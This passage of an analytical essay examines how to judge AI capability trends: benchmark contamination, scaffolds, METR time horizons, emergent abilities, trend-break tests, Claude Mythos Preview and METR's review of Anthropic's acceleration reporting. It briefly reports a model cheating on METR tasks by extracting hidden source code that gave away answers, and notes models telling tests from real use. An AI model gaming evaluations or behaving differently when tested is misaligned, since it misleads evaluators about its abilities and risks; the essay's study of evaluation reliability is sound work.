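A model can score well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Researchers can check for this by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, though most leading models did about as well on both. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a harder test of fixing software faults, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends secret question sets and tests that change every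 month.

A better test set-up can also raise a score. Evaluators connect a model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and passes back the results. Suppose an old model scores 40% in last year's scaffold and a new model scores 60% in this year's. If the old model scores 55% in this year's scaffold, most of the rise came from the scaffold. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, raised this possibility in May 2026 about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent gain in coding probably came from added tools, such as software that runs and checks code. Customers still benefit from such a gain, but it is weaker evidence that the models themselves are improving faster.

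Cheating can distort a result far more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of solving the task. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Evaluators can look for this by reading the records of successful runs, and can then recalculate the score under different rules:

| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
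|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion was sensible, but it relied on the premise that the trend was continuing, so the model cannot also count as new evidence for that premise.

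A changed metric can make progress look faster without any new model. In January 2026 METR replaced the set of tasks behind its time horizons and published results for both sets (METR 2026). The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. Anyone who compared an older announcement with the new figure would have seen the doubling time shrink by a fifth. Scoring the same models on both sets, as METR did, shows that the difference came from the change of tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues cut the doubling time in their forecast by a similar amount that April, so part of their revision may reflect the new tasks. The shorter figure could well be more accurate, but that would mean progress had already been that fast for some time.

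Equal proportional rises in time horizon may also reflect unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. Time horizons could have risen rapidly while they were still measured in minutes, without any acceleration in the underlying ability.

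A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything on it, which leaves too few failures to estimate their limits well. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the 95% interval for the length of task that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete ran from about 5 to 61 hours, and a correction to METR's calculations lowered the central estimate from 14.5 hours to 12. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Analysts can check for saturation by counting the tasks a model still fails and retesting it on harder ones. METR added much longer tasks in November.

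These faults can hide a real jump as well as create a false one. If a model already solves every task in a test, a more capable successor cannot score higher. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability before release.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

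A scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, even when the test hasn't changed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

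*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that an apparent leap in ability often comes from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10. As *p* rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the score rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%. A researcher who scored each digit separately would see steady progress. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gave credit only for an exact match.

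Not every jump is an error of measurement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that some abilities appeared abruptly even under smoother scoring, once a model's training error fell below a certain level. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters in practice, since a program with one wrong line may not run. A company that buys the program experiences a jump whether or not a finer measure would have predicted it. Forecasters do best to follow the finer score for early warning and the all-or-nothing score for practical consequences.

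### How often technologies leap

Knowing how often real leaps occur helps an analyst judge whether a surprising score is real. AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for such leaps and reported its main results in 2020. It found ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the previous rate, including the first atomic bombs and the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. The trends it studied averaged about one such leap per thousand years. The group had picked many of these trends because someone suspected a leap, so the rate for an ordinary trend is probably lower.

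This base rate is a reason for caution, but it does not transfer easily to AI. Most AI benchmarks are only a few years old, so nobody knows what a century of progress on them would look like. At a doubling time of 131 days, a model one year ahead of the trend would have a time horizon seven times as long as expected. A government planning for AI-assisted cyberattacks should treat that as a leap, even though AI Impacts would not have counted it as one.

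Measurement errors are probably much more common than jumps in capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 100 new AI results, 2 reflect a real jump, 10 contain an error large enough to look like one, and the rest are unremarkable. A result that looks like a jump then has only a 17% chance of being one. If a check catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 10% of the real jumps, an apparent jump that passes has a 47% chance of being real. A second, independent check of the same accuracy would raise this to 80%. Running the first check again would add little, since it would probably miss the same errors.

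### Testing for a break in the trend

Several results that each pass such checks can still be ordinary scatter around an unchanged trend. The change-point methods described earlier estimate when a rate changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes a different approach and asks which curve would have predicted later results best. This matters because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly. The test works as follows:

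1. Take the results up to a cut-off date and fit eight curves to them, from a straight line to a hyperbola that shoots up to infinity at some future date.
2. Measure how far each curve misses the results of the next six months.
3. Move the cut-off forward by one result, and repeat.
4. Remove results from the data, one or a few at a time, to see whether another curve would then have done best.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a run of frequent releases can look like faster progress. It applied the test to four measures: METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), a combined mathematics score, a broad capability index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Progress had accelerated on three of the four. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps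 before answering. Progress was two to three times as fast among the reasoning models.

WeirdML was the only one of the four measures that did not accelerate. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on this setting in training. It also had only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Their trends come largely from the same models, so the trends are not independent evidence. Researchers also knew when reasoning models had arrived before they tested for a break at that point, which made a good fit easier to find.

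Epoch AI's broad index comes from a method that Ho and colleagues described in December 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It places models and benchmarks on a single scale. The predicted score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because some models have taken both older and newer tests, the scale can continue after any one test saturates. It is also less exposed to a fault in a single test, though it cannot correct a fault that most of them share.

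Ho and colleagues found that the scale could detect rapid accelerations. How quickly it can do so depends on how widely results scatter around the trend. Suppose capability has been rising by 15 points a year, the rate suddenly doubles, and one leading model appears each month exactly on the new trend. Individual results normally scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points, and an observer initially gives the doubling a 2% probability. The observer should raise that probability to 24% after three months and 88% after four. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the probability is only about 8% after four months and passes 50% in the sixth. These calculations assume that the observer knows the month in which the rate changed, so a real detection would take longer.

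The latest time horizons show how hard it is to detect a change of rate in one series. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on the new tasks. METR's previous estimate was 129 days, or 4.2 months, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 5.2 months. The new figure falls inside that interval, and METR had changed its tasks again. The shorter doubling time is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, even though the pace itself, about tenfold a year, is extraordinary.

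### Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart on 8 May 2026. The early version it tested had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which is about 2.07 times (1.05 doublings) the previous best of 1.5 hours, set by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

How surprising this was depends on whether one goes by the dates the results were posted or the dates the models came out. METR added the Gemini result on 15 April, according to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so someone following the chart saw the record double in 23 days. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February and Mythos in April, about two months apart. At the 131-day doubling time METR had published in January, the record would have risen in two months from 1.5 hours to about 2 hours 4 minutes. (That rate is for 50% horizons, but METR finds that the 80% trend is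 very similar.) Mythos reached one and a half times that level, about two and a half months ahead of the trend.

The error bars are wider than this gap. The 95% interval was 1.6 to 6.7 hours for Mythos and 52 minutes to 2 hours 39 minutes for Gemini. If the two errors are independent, the excess over the trend is about 0.9 standard deviations, and an excess at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the trend had not changed. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the errors are probably not fully independent, which would make the comparison somewhat more precise. Even so, the excess is well below the level that would cast doubt on the trend under Box's check.

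The 50% horizon looked even more ordinary. It rose from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 17.4 hours for Mythos, a factor of 1.45, while the trend predicted 1.37. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the true gain could have been larger. Marcus cited a graph by Ramez Naam that also showed Mythos not far off the trend on Epoch AI's broader index.

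Part of the surprise at Mythos came from forecasts that were already too low. The expert panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, but the existing trend pointed to almost 8, and Mythos did not depart much from that trend.

Only later results could distinguish a single surge from a lasting change, as with the patrol-boat counts around the island. Zvi writes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models no longer fit that account. It was reasonable for a forecaster to keep the old trend in May, but by November there was good reason to reconsider it.

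### Indicators fixed in advance

Forecasters could argue about Mythos partly because few of them had said beforehand what result would change their minds. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed organising warnings about AI by separating indicators, which are events that might happen, from indications, which are evidence that those events have happened. This keeps readers from mistaking a long list of alarming possibilities for a record of what has occurred.

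Sarma and colleagues suggest two such indicators. If AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines. The first could arrive soon. A time horizon of 27 hours needs about 1.6 doublings to reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, which would take less than six months at METR's November rate. But planners may not have had in mind a 50% success rate on tidy test tasks, so they would need to specify the success rate and the kind of project now. The second indicator is harder to use because there is no agreed way to measure the share of research that AI has automated.

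Anthropic's safety policy includes an indicator for AI-accelerated progress, with a threshold that the company treats as met if it observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had also become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating. When an indicator depends on a saturated test, the lack of a signal is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

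In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse to reveal much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which prompted several of the revised forecasts described earlier. METR based this estimate mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident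 that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Progress on the index had only doubled, so either they overestimated the effect or something else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, limited the pace of research. Either way, a forecaster who treated the staff's estimate as the speedup in research would have expected far more acceleration than the index showed.

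METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", but privately gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

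The numbers in the two versions hardly differ, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them. "Not yet 2" suggests that the company is safely below the line, while "about 2, and possibly more" means that it may have crossed. The private version also said, however, that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not describe herself as part of the investigation, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

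METR published its findings on 5 November. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a company report on where it stood against its policy, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

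The policy's wording made this possible. If the threshold is 2, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies only about a 40% chance that the true figure is above it, and growth in the index is not quite the same as the speed-up AI has caused. A company that waited for a clear observation might have waited for months while its models kept improving. Counting an expected speed-up allows it to act sooner, as the island's neighbour should when the chance of a pressure campaign is still well below half. But outsiders can't check what a company expects, so it could also delay by expecting less. Anthropic's threshold would be easier to check if the company published in advance which index it will use and how many months of faster growth would count.

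### Secret models and repeatable tests

Like intelligence analysts, outsiders trying to judge AI progress have to deal with secrecy and ambiguous evidence. The models behind the latest acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased when METR studied them, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster. Intelligence agencies make a similar argument when they withhold their sources, as they did with the 2007 Iran estimate, and in both cases readers must trust the people who saw the evidence.

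The sources also have interests in the results. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR did its study. Rapid progress attracts investors, but passing a safety threshold brings scrutiny and may bring delay, so the company had reasons both to exaggerate its progress and to play it down. An analyst who knows only that the company has an interest cannot tell whether to adjust its figures up or down. METR has less of a conflict because it takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it depends on them for access. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

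People can often repeat an AI test, whereas intelligence analysts could not rerun September 1962 to see how often such shipments to Cuba contained missiles. METR runs each task six times and typically needs at least a week or two to evaluate a model. It can also score the same runs under another rule, as it did with the cheating. Because METR publishes its data, Fithian could fit a different curve to its results. Doubts about a public model should therefore seldom last for years. Repetition corrects only some errors, though. If the answers were in the training data, the model will do just as well on the tenth run, and only a different test will expose the problem.

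When a model is unreleased, outsiders are more like the Americans who could not question Curveball. They can read the company's figures and METR's opinion of them, but they cannot run their own tests until the company releases the model or another of similar strength. A forecaster who hears in November that unreleased models are far ahead can write down what public models should be able to do by spring if that is true, and lower the probability of a lasting acceleration if those models fall short.
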